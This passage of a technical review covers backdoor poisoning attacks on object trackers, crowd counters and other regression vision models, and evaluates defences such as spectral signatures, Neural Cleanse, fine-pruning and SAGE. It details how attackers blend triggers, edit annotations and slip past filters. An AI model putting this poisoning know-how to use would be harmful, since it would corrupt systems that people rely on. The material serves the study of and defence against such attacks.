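| Whole videos, moved boxes | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Whole videos, correct boxes | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

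(A few other cells in the paper's tables look like misprints, such as a size ratio of 0.120 in a row where the others are around 1, but this set of results is consistent.)

The clean-label attack was about as strong as the dirty-label one when the attacker poisoned whole videos, but it could hardly shrink the box when the attacker poisoned random frames. This is probably because trackers train on pairs of frames. A randomly poisoned frame is usually paired with a clean one, so the tracker rarely has to match the pattern in the template with the pattern in the search region. When the whole video is poisoned, both frames contain the pattern.

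The attacker controls the box only approximately. On SiamFC++, a setting of 0.4 produced a slope of at most 0.29 on GOT10K and 0.33 on OTB100, so the box appears to lag behind the path the attacker wanted. Results varied with the tracker when the attacker tried to control size and path together. In the attack that shrinks the box while moving it, the clean-label version with whole videos reached an IoU of 0.54 on SiamFC++ with GOT10K, compared with 0.19 for a clean tracker. On SiamRPN++ with OTB100, it reached 0.24, compared with 0.11. The low values for clean trackers suggest that the IoU measures overlap with the box the attacker intended. If so, the box on SiamRPN++ often matched the intended one poorly.

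*TSBA* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two placements in a two-stage, poison-only attack that puts triggers on the object and on a chosen part of the background. Instead of using a fixed pattern, it optimises the triggers with two losses. One is contrastive, like the loss in TAT that compares features, and the other penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the trigger smoother and harder to notice.

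They report that the attack works better than earlier ones and lowers the performance of siamese trackers, transformer trackers and trackers that use information from several frames. The result for the last group is the most interesting, because one such tracker, DiMP, best resisted the clean-label version of BadTrack. As with other optimised triggers, however, only testing the trigger on a clean tracker can show how much of the effect comes from the poisoning. Zhang and colleagues present TSBA as an answer to earlier attacks that were either untargeted or needed control of the training. The attack by Gu and colleagues, from September 2025, had neither limitation.

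## 2022: crowd counting

A crowd counter outputs a density map whose sum is the number of people, so an attacker changes the count rather than a class or box. An attacker might want a low count to hide a gathering, or a high one to cause a false alarm. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) believe their paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, was the first to study backdoors in this task. A small patch used as the trigger hardly changed the count, but a picture of rain blended over the whole image cut it to about a quarter.

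### How a density map holds a count

Annotators mark each head with a dot. Networks have difficulty learning from a map of single dots because almost every value in it is zero, as *Revisiting Crowd Counting* (2022) explains. The training software therefore blurs each dot over the neighbouring pixels, with weights that add up to 1. In the invented example below, two heads are in the middle row, in columns 2 and 4. Each contributes 0.40 at its centre, 0.10 on each side and 0.05 at each corner.

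| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle row | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Bottom row | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The two blurs overlap in column 3, where their values add together, and the map sums to 2.00. If a head were in column 1, a fifth of its blur would fall outside the image, and it would count as only 0.80. *Spatiotemporal Modeling for Crowd Counting in Videos* (2017) corrects this by rescaling the map to match the true count.

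Real maps use a wider, bell-shaped blur. *CSRNet* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2018) introduced a convolutional counter that later attackers often targeted. For ShanghaiTech B, a set of 716 street photographs, the paper used a blur with a standard deviation of 15 pixels, so the centre of a lone head has a value of about 0.0007. For the denser crowds of ShanghaiTech A, the blur is narrower where people stand closer together.

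CSRNet's training minimises the squared pixel-by-pixel difference between the predicted and true maps. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 counting models on ShanghaiTech B, whose test images contain 124 people on average. CSRNet's error averaged 11.4 people, about 9% of the average crowd, and the best model's averaged 6.3, about 5%. An attack therefore has to change the count by much more than 10% to stand out from ordinary errors.

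### Why a small patch fails

Sun and colleagues put 5 × 5 patches on 20% of CSRNet's training images and deleted many of the head annotations in those images. When they added the patch to a test image, the predicted density map still looked much like the map for the clean image. They think the network has difficulty connecting a few pixels to a large map when a dense crowd fills the rest of the image, and they show that a small trigger disturbs only the density near it.

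CSRNet's architecture suggests a more specific reason. Its layer sizes imply that each value in its density map depends on a square of the image about 284 pixels wide. A ShanghaiTech B photograph has 1024 × 768 pixels, so a 5 × 5 patch can affect at most about a tenth of the map. To reduce a count from 100 to 20, the attacker has to remove density everywhere, including where the patch cannot affect the output.

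CSRNet's training procedure probably makes this worse. Li and colleagues cut each training image into crops a quarter of its size, and Sun and colleagues followed the networks' original training procedures. If an image has a patch in one corner, three of its four quarters have missing annotations but no trigger, so the network has no visible cue for why those annotations are missing. A trigger that covers the whole image appears in every crop.

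These reasons may not apply to every counter. *Context-Aware Crowd Counting* (Liu, Salzmann and Fua, 2018) describes CAN, a network whose features include an average over the entire image, so a patch could in principle affect the whole map. Sun and colleagues attacked CAN with rain as the trigger, but they tested small triggers only on CSRNet.

A small patch can work on other tasks whose output is a map. *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attacked networks that estimate the depth at every pixel of a photograph. Its trigger, a white patch, made such a network replace the entire depth map with one the attacker had chosen. The size of the output therefore can't fully explain the failure on CSRNet.

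Sun and colleagues also tested intermediate trigger sizes on ShanghaiTech A, comparing blended squares of falling snow 200, 400 or 500 pixels wide with snow over the whole image. The larger the trigger, the closer the count came to the attacker's target. Rain and snow also worked better than a pattern of light. They attribute this to the many scattered streaks and flakes, which interfere with the heads in the image. The evidence for this explanation is weak because they compared only three patterns, which may also differ in brightness and contrast.

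### Editing the images and the head counts

The attack is poison-only and dirty-label, so the attacker edits some of the training images and the files that list the head positions in them. The attacker stretches the trigger, a picture of rain, snow or light, to the size of the training image and blends it in at 30% opacity, as Chen and colleagues had blended a cartoon into photographs of faces. The photograph loses 30% of its brightness wherever the trigger is black, so if the rain picture is mostly black between the streaks, the blend also darkens the whole photograph.

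The attacker then picks a target ratio ρ, the desired count divided by the true count, and edits the annotations to match. Sun and colleagues call the attack DMBA, for "density manipulation backdoor attack", and present three versions of it.

| Version | Target ratio | Change to the annotations | Example with 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMBA⁻ | Below 1 | Deletes randomly chosen heads | ρ = 0.2 leaves 20 heads |
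| DMBA⁺ | Between 1 and 2 | Adds false heads near real ones | ρ = 1.5 gives 150 heads |
| DMBA⁺⁺ | 2 or more | Multiplies the density map by ρ | ρ = 3 gives a map that sums to 300 |

The paper's description of DMBA⁻ contains an error. In its text and formula, the attacker deletes a share ρ of the heads, which would leave 80 of the 100 heads at ρ = 0.2. But the paper also states that ρ = 1 means no attack and ρ = 0 means everyone disappears, and the counts in its results fall towards 20%. So ρ must be the share of heads that the attacker keeps.

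To place the false heads in DMBA⁺, the attacker calculates the average distance from a real head to its three nearest neighbours, then puts new heads on a circle around the real one with a radius of half that distance. If the circle has no free positions, the attacker shrinks it. Sun and colleagues also tried scaling up the map for these moderate targets, but found this less accurate.

DMBA⁺⁺ requires more access than the other two versions because the attacker has to change the finished density map, which victims usually compute themselves from a list of head positions. For a whole-number target, listing each head several times might have the same effect if the victim's software adds up repeated positions instead of ignoring them.

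Deleting heads at random probably has much the same effect on the network as scaling the map. The network cannot predict which 20 of 100 heads the attacker would have kept in a new image, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error gives every head a fifth of its normal density. A well-trained backdoored counter should therefore produce a fainter map of the entire crowd rather than 20 clear dots.

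### Results on five networks and four datasets

The table below shows the average ratio of predicted to true count on ShanghaiTech B, with rain as the trigger and 10% of the training images poisoned. Sun and colleagues trained a separate network for each target.

| Network | No rain, target 0.2 | Rain, target 0.2 | Rain, target 0.5 | Rain, target 1.5 | Rain, target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 2.54 |
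| BayesianCC | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 1.48 | 2.56 |
| CAN | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 1.49 | 3.05 |
| SFANet | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 1.43 | 3.03 |
| KDMG | 1.02 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 1.44 | 2.48 |

(The formula printed in the paper also divides the ratio for triggered images by the target. A perfect attack would then score 1, and an unchanged count would score 5 at a target of 0.2. The tables can't follow that formula, because they give about 1 for a failed attack with that target.)

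With a target of 0.2 times the true count, counts on triggered images fell to between 0.16 and 0.59 times the true count, while counts on clean images stayed within 7% of it on average. BayesianCC learns from head positions instead of a density map, but the attack worked on it too. SFANet's counts were the hardest to bring down to the target, and its results were erratic. With 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the images poisoned, its counts on triggered images were 0.44, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.34 times the true count. Differences between single training runs may explain part of this variation.

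Sun and colleagues conclude that extreme targets are harder to reach, because the network learns mostly from normal maps, which override very sparse or very dense ones. Averaged over the five networks, the count was 0.03 above a target of 0.5 and 0.11 above a target of 0.2. It was 0.06 below a target of 1.5 and 0.27 below a target of 3. The differences between these targets are smaller relative to the change the attacker wanted. The attack achieved 93% of that change at 0.5, 86% at 0.2, 89% at 1.5 and 87% at 3. It achieved the least, 72%, at the mildest target, 1.2.

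*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a classifier reports only the class with the highest score, so a trigger that falls short of its full effect still succeeds if it puts the target class first. A regression network outputs numbers rather than choosing a class, so any weakness in the trigger's effect changes the output.

On the other datasets, Sun and colleagues attacked only CSRNet. At a target of 0.2 and a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered ratio was 0.29 on ShanghaiTech A, 0.25 on Venice (frames from a crowded square) and 0.39 on TRANCOS, where the network counts vehicles. They write that ShanghaiTech A was notably harder to attack than the rest and conclude that dense, varied scenes have some natural robustness. Their table doesn't support this, because at this poisoning rate ShanghaiTech A didn't have the largest error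 for any of the five targets they tried on all four datasets.

The evidence that the backdoor leaves clean performance intact is also weaker than it looks, because overcounts and undercounts can cancel out in the average ratio. A counter that reports half the crowd in one image and 1.5 times the crowd in another has an average ratio of exactly 1. In their tests of defences, Sun and colleagues report a mean error of 92.4 people for a backdoored CSRNet on ShanghaiTech A before any defence. This seems to be the error on clean images, where the average ratio was 1.03. Liu and colleagues list an error of 68.2 for an ordinary CSRNet on the same dataset. Some of the difference may come from how Sun and colleagues trained the network, but a victim who compared the error with published results would probably notice the gap.

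In a few cases, even the average ratio reveals the attack. SFANet overcounted clean crowds by 17% when the target was 2 and by 23% when it was 3. On Venice, CSRNet counted 91% of the people after clean training and 84% after the 0.2 attack.

### What the rain does without a backdoor

Rain over an image can make even an unpoisoned crowd-counting network miscount. Sun and colleagues measured this effect and also trained networks on rainy images with correct annotations. The table gives the ratios on rainy test images from ShanghaiTech B.

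| Network | Clean training | Rain in 10% of training images, correct annotations | Rain in 10%, target 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| BayesianCC | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| CAN | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| SFANet | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| KDMG | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

The rain alone shifted a clean network's count by up to 25%, up or down. Networks trained on rainy images with correct annotations learned to ignore the rain, so the altered head counts caused the large drops.

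Results for small target increases are harder to interpret. When the target was 1.2 times the true count on ShanghaiTech B, adding rain raised the backdoored CSRNet's count to 1.13 times the true count and a clean CSRNet's to 1.25 times. An attacker who wanted a 20% overcount would therefore have come closer by adding the rain without poisoning the training data.

Hasan and Peng tested current crowd counters on 23 kinds of image damage, including rain and snow. The mildest, a cast shadow, raised the average error by 11.5%, so rain and snow must have raised it by more. An operator who saw low counts in apparently rainy images might therefore blame the weather.

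Sun and colleagues suggest that such triggers would be easy to simulate in the real world, but they tested only pictures blended in digitally, so their experiments don't show whether real rain would activate the backdoor. If it did, the counts would collapse every time it rained, and the operator would soon investigate. An attacker can't make it rain at a chosen moment, so they would have to alter the camera's images before they reach the counting model. Someone with that access could also replace the images with old footage of an empty street.

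### How many images the attacker needs

Counting datasets are small because annotators have to mark every head. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, so they amount to few images. The last column gives CSRNet's ratio at a target of 0.2.

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned at 5% | Poisoned at 10% | Poisoned at 20% | Ratio at 5%, 10%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 300 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 0.33, 0.29, 0.25 |
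| ShanghaiTech B | 400 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.33, 0.24, 0.22 |
| Venice | 80 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.34, 0.25, 0.23 |

Poisoning four frames made CSRNet miss about two thirds of the people in the Venice dataset. Its frames all come from four video sequences, so the test scenes may closely resemble the poisoned ones. The ShanghaiTech B result is better evidence that a few images are enough, since poisoning 20 photographs had almost the same effect there.

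The number of altered annotations is much larger. An image in ShanghaiTech B has about 124 heads on average, so poisoning 40 of them at a target of 0.2 means deleting roughly 4,000 dots. Anyone who opened one of these images with its annotations would see about 25 marked heads in a crowd of 124, though Sun and colleagues argue that changing only part of a density map is stealthier than replacing all of it.

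### A second study of counting

*Vulnerability and Defense* (Luo, 2025) appears to be the only later backdoor study of crowd counting. Luo added poisoned copies of 40 ShanghaiTech B images to the 400 originals. The trigger was a Hello Kitty picture stretched over the whole image at 10% opacity, much fainter than the rain. Luo attacked CSRNet and CLIP-EBC, a newer model that divides the image into blocks and classifies each block into a range of counts.

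Luo considers an attack on an image successful if the predicted count is off by more than 10% in the direction the attacker wanted. Accuracy is the share of clean images for which the predicted count is within 10% of the true count.

| Change to the annotations | CSRNet accuracy | CSRNet success | CLIP-EBC accuracy | CLIP-EBC success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | – | 76.6% | – |
| 100 heads added | 40.5% | 21.2% | 67.7% | 37.0% |
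| 100 heads removed | 41.1% | 95.9% | 73.7% | 95.6% |
| Heads doubled | 49.6% | 86.7% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Heads halved | 41.1% | 93.7% | 81.6% | 59.8% |

CSRNet's accuracy fell by 19 to 28 percentage points, though Luo writes that it did not fall much. The paper gives the success rate of doubling on CSRNet as 86.7% in one table and 54.4% in another. The threshold for success is also low. A clean CSRNet was wrong by more than 10% on nearly a third of clean images, so some of the successes would have happened without a trigger. The 21.2% for added heads may not reflect a backdoor, and Luo gives no results for the trigger on a clean model.

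The attack also rarely produced the count in the altered annotations. When Luo halved the number of annotated heads, CLIP-EBC's count was 10% to 30% too low on 54% of the triggered images and more than 30% too low on only 6%. Sun and colleagues had reduced CSRNet's count to 47% of the true count with the same target and a similar number of poisoned images. Luo's fainter trigger may explain the difference, but the clean originals left in the training set could also have weakened the attack.

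Little work on backdoors in crowd counters has followed. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues lists object detection, semantic segmentation and face recognition as the tasks that researchers increasingly study beyond image classification. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting*, Anisha, Wang and Chellappan instead attack counters at test time, using adversarial perturbations that work on both density-map models and models that output head positions.

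### Other networks that output numbers

Regression backdoors slightly predate the attack on crowd counting. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) planted one in a network that prices financial derivatives. They surrounded the mislabelled examples with correctly labelled ones so that the network gave wrong prices only in a small region of its inputs. They found that the attack needed this step to succeed.

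In later work on images, small triggers succeeded on several tasks with short outputs. Du and colleagues used fixed patches, warping and two other kinds of trigger on networks that estimate the direction of a person's gaze or the angle of their head. These networks output only two or three numbers, which the attacker sets to the same values for every triggered image. *SecureGaze* (2025) showed that physical objects can also be triggers for gaze estimation. In *Invisibility Cloak* (2024), small patches make people disappear from the output of networks that locate their joints. *6DAttack* (2025) uses three-dimensional objects as triggers to falsify the estimated position and orientation of another object.

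A lane detector also outputs numbers, and altered annotations can make it predict rotated lanes. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the rotation attack turned the predicted lanes by 18.5 degrees even on the most resistant detector. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses an image generator to make triggers that suit the road scene, and describes backdoors in lane detection as largely unexplored.

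*BadDepth* describes the attack closest to crowd counting, because a depth network also outputs a map. The attack aims to remove one car from the depth map and leave everything else unchanged. Guo and colleagues put a 40 × 40 white patch on the car in 10% of the training images, deleted the car's depth values and filled the gap with another network's estimate of what was behind the car. Across four networks, the predicted depth was still within about 25% of the truth for 17% to 33% of the car's pixels, while clean networks scored over 95% on whole images. Training with rotated, resized and weather-affected triggers made more difference when conditions changed, with an average share of 18% to 38%, compared with 48% to 66% for an ordinary patch.

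An attacker could try the same thing on a crowd counter by deleting only the heads near a patch. A patch can affect CSRNet's output over that distance, so the attack might hide a small group of people, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Luo tested it.

The goal of the attack in *I2I Backdoor* (2024) is closer to that of Sun and colleagues, since it changes the entire output. The attack makes networks that sharpen or denoise pictures return a particular unrelated image. The trigger is an adversarial perturbation computed to work on many pictures, so a clean network may also respond to it.

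In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that predict where a person will look, and for how long, while searching a picture for an object. Their triggers were a white patch covering 0.9% of the picture, an invisible character in the text that names the object, or both. To make the predicted search longer, they added stops to the training examples. This succeeded up to 93.5% of the time with as few as 540 poisoned examples, 2.5% of the training set. Redirecting the search to a different object worked at most 61% of the time.

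## From 2018: defences built for image classifiers, and their results on other tasks

The owner of a vision model can defend it against backdoors at three points. Before training, they can search the dataset for poisoned examples. After training, they can test the model for a backdoor or try to repair it. Once the model is in use, they can alter each input to try to disrupt the trigger. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the last two options. Researchers designed most of these defences for image classifiers with one target class, and each defence assumes something about how a backdoor changes the data or the model. Several of these assumptions fail for trackers and crowd counters.

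### Searching the training set

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, assumes that poisoned examples stand out in a network's feature space. A network recognises mislabelled images by their trigger, so among all the images labelled "bird", the poisoned ones should differ from the rest in a shared direction. To find it, the defender does the following:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
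2. For each class, take the network's features r_i for every image with that label, and subtract the class average r̄.
3. Find the direction v, a list of numbers with length 1, along which these differences vary most. This is the v that maximises Σ (v · (r_i − r̄))², and a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives it directly.
4. Score each image by (v · (r_i − r̄))².
5. Delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

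The method works only if the poison adds enough variance to determine v. For example, the poisoned images in a class might lie 10 units from the clean ones in one direction, while the clean images have a variance of 2 in another, perhaps because some birds are flying and others are sitting. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the poison adds a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, so v points towards the poisoned images. At 1% it adds only 0.99, so v points along the difference between flying and sitting birds, and the defender deletes clean images.

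Two related filters failed in this way in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (Schulth, Berghoff and Neu, 2022). Activation clustering splits the images of a class into two groups by their features, assuming that one group will be the poison. Heatmap clustering, the researchers' own method, instead groups images by which pixels influenced the network's decision. The researchers put a 3 × 3 sticker on German 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs.

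| Share of the 80 km/h class poisoned | Attack success | Poison found by activation clustering | Poison found by heatmap clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 20.7% | 90.8% |
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 2%, both filters missed every poisoned image and flagged about 46% of the clean ones, while the attack still worked every time. The defender also had the advantage of already knowing which class to examine.

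### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, needs a trained model and some clean images but no training data. It assumes that changing only a few pixels is enough to make a backdoored model assign pictures of many kinds to the attacker's target class, such as "ship". Without a backdoor, this would normally require changing many pixels.

For each class t, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern δ that minimise

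Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · δ), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

over clean images x. The first term is small when the pattern sends the images to class t. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it favours patterns that cover few pixels, and λ sets the balance between the two. The defender then compares the mask sizes of all the classes. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. (The constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations.) If a class has an unusually small mask and an index above 2, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor.

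In an invented example with ten classes, the masks for nine classes measure 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90 and 95 pixels, and the mask for the tenth measures 20. The median is 81 and the median distance from it is 6.5. The tenth class has an index of 61 / (1.4826 × 6.5) = 6.3, and no other class exceeds 1.5. The defender now knows the probable target class and has an approximate trigger. They can add the trigger to clean images, see which neurons respond most, and remove those neurons.

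The search has to run once per class, which is slow for models with hundreds of classes. The method also depends on one class differing from the others. In the BadNets attack that relabelled every digit as the next one up, all ten classes were targets, so an outlier test would have had no normal classes for comparison.

### Repairing the model and altering its inputs

Fine-pruning assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are inactive on clean inputs. In 2017, Gu and colleagues had seen neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. A defender doesn't have the trigger, but can look for neurons that stay inactive on clean images. In Dunnett and colleagues' description, the defender ranks the filters in the last convolutional layer by their average activation on clean images and removes the least active first. The defender stops when accuracy on a held-out set falls below a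 chosen limit, then trains the network briefly on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

Adversarial neuron pruning makes a different assumption, that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. If someone shifts all the weights of a backdoored classifier slightly in the most harmful direction, it makes more errors than a clean one, and the errors lean towards the target class even though no image has the trigger. The defender looks for a mask m, with one value between 0 and 1 per filter, that minimises

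λ · L(m · w) + (1 − λ) · max L((m + ξ) · w)

Here w stands for the weights, L is the loss on clean images, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The maximum is over shifts ξ of limited size. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second favours masks that switch off the fragile filters. The defender then removes the filters with low mask values.

Fine-tuning on clean data is a simpler defence. Huang and colleagues explain its use by catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old behaviour when they learn something new. This explanation assumes that training on clean images changes the weights the backdoor uses. It may not, because clean images lack the trigger and so produce no error that would change those weights. Researchers who later improved on fine-tuning found that it hardly altered the size of the weights in the final layer.

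The defender can also alter inputs before the model processes them, for example by shifting their colours, resizing them or adding noise. This works only if the backdoor needs something very close to the original trigger. Attackers can make the backdoor less sensitive to such changes by varying the trigger during training, as in several of the attacks on detectors and trackers.

### Sixteen repair methods compared

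Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 ways to repair a backdoored classifier against eight attacks, including patches, blended patterns, sine stripes, image-specific noise and warping. Combining the attacks with three datasets, four architectures and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% gave 288 backdoored settings. The researchers gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each case with different images, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

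None of the newer pruning methods improved on the typical results of fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. Adversarial neuron pruning was about as good, though its results varied more, and it did better than two methods designed to improve on it. Neural Cleanse, which the researchers ran only on CIFAR-10 because it needs so much computation, was clearly worse than fine-pruning at removing backdoors. Of the methods based on fine-tuning, two lowered attack success more reliably than plain fine-tuning, but they also reduced clean accuracy more. FT-SAM looks for weights that still work after small shifts, and SAU generates perturbations that act like triggers and trains the model to ignore them.

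With most defences, the attacker's median success rate was low, but the defence failed in a minority of cases. Backdoors triggered by blended patterns and image-specific noise were the hardest to remove, and even for ordinary patches the results of most defences varied widely. Defences based on fine-tuning lost more clean accuracy when the defender had fewer images, presumably because the model overfitted to them.

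A defender can't tell where in this distribution their repair falls, because without the trigger they can measure clean accuracy but not the attack's success rate. They can therefore tune the repair's settings only to protect clean accuracy, without knowing whether the repair worked. Dunnett and colleagues also found that repaired models often failed to give triggered images their correct labels, even with the two best methods. A repaired model might no longer classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, but it could still misread it.

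### A filter that uses confirmed poison

All of these repairs assume that the defender has images they know to be clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite evidence that this assumption is weak. In one study they describe, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same study found that the performance of defences that rely on a trusted clean set collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned.

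SAGE is a data filter that uses a few confirmed examples of both kinds. The default set for CIFAR-10 is 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Han and colleagues first train a network on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together in feature space. For each image i in the suspect dataset, they then calculate

g_i = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · g_j / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

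where j runs over the 22 confirmed images, sim is the similarity of two images' features, and g_j is 1 for poison and 0 for clean. A larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The result is a weighted average between 0 and 1, and they delete the image if it is at least 0.5. No part of the method trains on the 22 images, so it can't overfit to them.

SAGE was tested on four clean-label attacks that poison 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, or 1% of the whole training set. Narcissus uses an optimised trigger. The three "Wicked" attacks use older triggers (a patch, a blended pattern and sine stripes) but poison images selected for the greatest effect. The table shows the attacks' success rates after each defence.

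| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Wicked, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 7.0% |
| Wicked, blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 56.8% | 10.2% |
| Wicked, stripes | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first rescaling the features, so that natural variation among clean images is less likely to hide the poison, but it still barely affected the patch attack. Confusion training adds mislabelled clean images to the training data so that the network can fit little except the poison. FLARE, which looks for abnormal activations in every layer, had the lowest attack success rates overall, but it deleted so much clean data that accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. Accuracy stayed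 above 90% with the other filters.

Han and colleagues call SAGE the only defence that suppresses the attacks without discarding too much data. That is fair for the three Wicked attacks but not for Narcissus, which activation clustering suppressed better while keeping accuracy at 90.2%, compared with 92.8% for SAGE. The remaining success rates of 13% to 46% would also be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

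The main difficulty with SAGE is obtaining the two confirmed poisoned images it needs, because professional annotators often miss such images. Han and colleagues suggest getting them from forensic work and incident response, so the method best suits a victim who has already discovered an attack and wants to find the remaining poisoned images.

### Video: one defence works and one does not

Nearly all the tests on other tasks come from papers that introduce an attack. Their authors have a reason to report that the attack survives, and they usually try each defence on only one model and one dataset. A defence's failure in these tests is therefore weaker evidence than a failure in a broad comparison. Its success deserves more attention because it goes against the authors' interest.

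The spectral signatures defence succeeded on video. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao and colleagues applied it to UCF-101's target class, which contained 71 clean clips and 30 poisoned ones.

| What the attacker added to the 30 clips | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch and perturbation | 28 | 2 |
| Optimised patch only | 29 | 1 |
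| Perturbation only | 12 | 18 |

The patch evidently made the poisoned clips stand out, since the perturbation by itself was close to undetectable. The filter removed exactly 30 clips each time, and a random choice of 30 would include about nine poisoned ones. Because 30 is also the number of clips poisoned, the test appears to give the defender information that a real defender would have to guess.

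Zhao and colleagues don't report the attack's success after retraining on the filtered data. They argue that it can exceed 40% with less than 1% of the data poisoned, but all 30 poisoned clips make up only 0.3% of the data, so that figure doesn't show whether the two that remained would be enough. Those two are about 3% of the target class, and they had found that success drops sharply when less than 20% of the class is poisoned. The filter probably stopped most of the backdoor, but it could not have stopped any part of the attack that works without poisoning.

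Neural Cleanse missed the same backdoor, with an anomaly index below 2. Zhao and colleagues think the patterns it reconstructs have much the same effect on the network's features as their own trigger. This would make sense if a small optimised patch can push a video network towards almost any class. The target class would then be no easier to reach than the others, and Neural Cleanse relies on it being easier.

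The third defence they tried, random sampling and cropping during training, only weakened the attack. They suggest that an attacker could compensate by poisoning more clips.

### Object detectors

A detector has classes, but a search like Neural Cleanse's is harder because the trigger can affect one box or all of them, and a vanished object has no target class. Chan and colleagues proposed a different kind of check, Detector Cleanse, in the paper that defined the four attacks on detectors. While the detector is in use, the defender mixes pieces of clean images into the area of a predicted box and measures the entropy of the new predictions, which is low when one class gets most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over several. Mixing in other content makes an ordinary object harder to recognise, but a trigger can keep forcing the same prediction, so the defender treats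 abnormal entropy as a sign of a backdoor.

This assumes that the trigger still works when its surroundings change. That may not hold for a backdoor like the one that activates when a person is under an umbrella, where the trigger is the relation between two objects rather than a pattern inside one box.

Chan and colleagues' own tests showed that fine-tuning on clean data works much better against attacks that change an object's predicted class than against the attack that causes false detections of people.

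### Trackers have no target class

A tracker has no classes for Neural Cleanse to search and no groups of images with the same label for spectral signatures to compare. A defender could search for a small pattern that makes the tracker lose its object, but covering part of an object can do that to a clean tracker too, so it would be hard to decide how small a pattern must be to count as suspicious.

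Li and colleagues therefore tested only defences that don't need a target class. They also left out data filters, because their attacker trains the tracker and the victim never sees the data. They used SiamFC++ on the OTB100 videos, with the trigger in the first frame. Without a defence, the backdoored tracker had a precision of 84.0% on clean videos and 25.5% on triggered ones.

For an object tracker, changing the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of every frame left precision on triggered videos below 40%, and adding random noise left it below 30%. The defender can't shift or crop frames as freely as with a classifier, because the tracker must report the object's position. Fine-tuning for 20 rounds on 5% or 10% of clean data helped more than the colour changes, but precision was still over 40 percentage points lower on triggered videos than on clean ones.

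The results for two other repairs show how little they recovered.

| Repair | Precision, clean videos | Precision, triggered videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 25.5% |
| Pruning 5% of channels | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| Pruning 20% of channels | 50.4% | 29.0% |
| Pruning 30% of channels | 43.3% | 21.7% |
| Mode connectivity repair, 5% clean data | 82.0% | 17.3% |
| Mode connectivity repair, 10% clean data | 84.1% | 22.1% |

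Pruning started with the channels that were least active on clean data. Removing the first 5% lowered precision by 33 points on clean videos and raised it by about 1 point on triggered videos. The idle-neuron assumption seems to fail here, since these channels were important for tracking and the backdoor did not depend on them. Part of the loss on clean videos may be due to how the defence was tested, because Li and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the tracker after pruning it, which fine-pruning requires.

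Mode connectivity repair trains a second backdoored tracker, then uses clean data to find a path between the two trackers' weights along which performance stays high. The defender keeps the model at the midpoint, assuming it will retain its clean performance but lose the backdoor. The defence preserved clean performance but made the tracker slightly worse on triggered videos.

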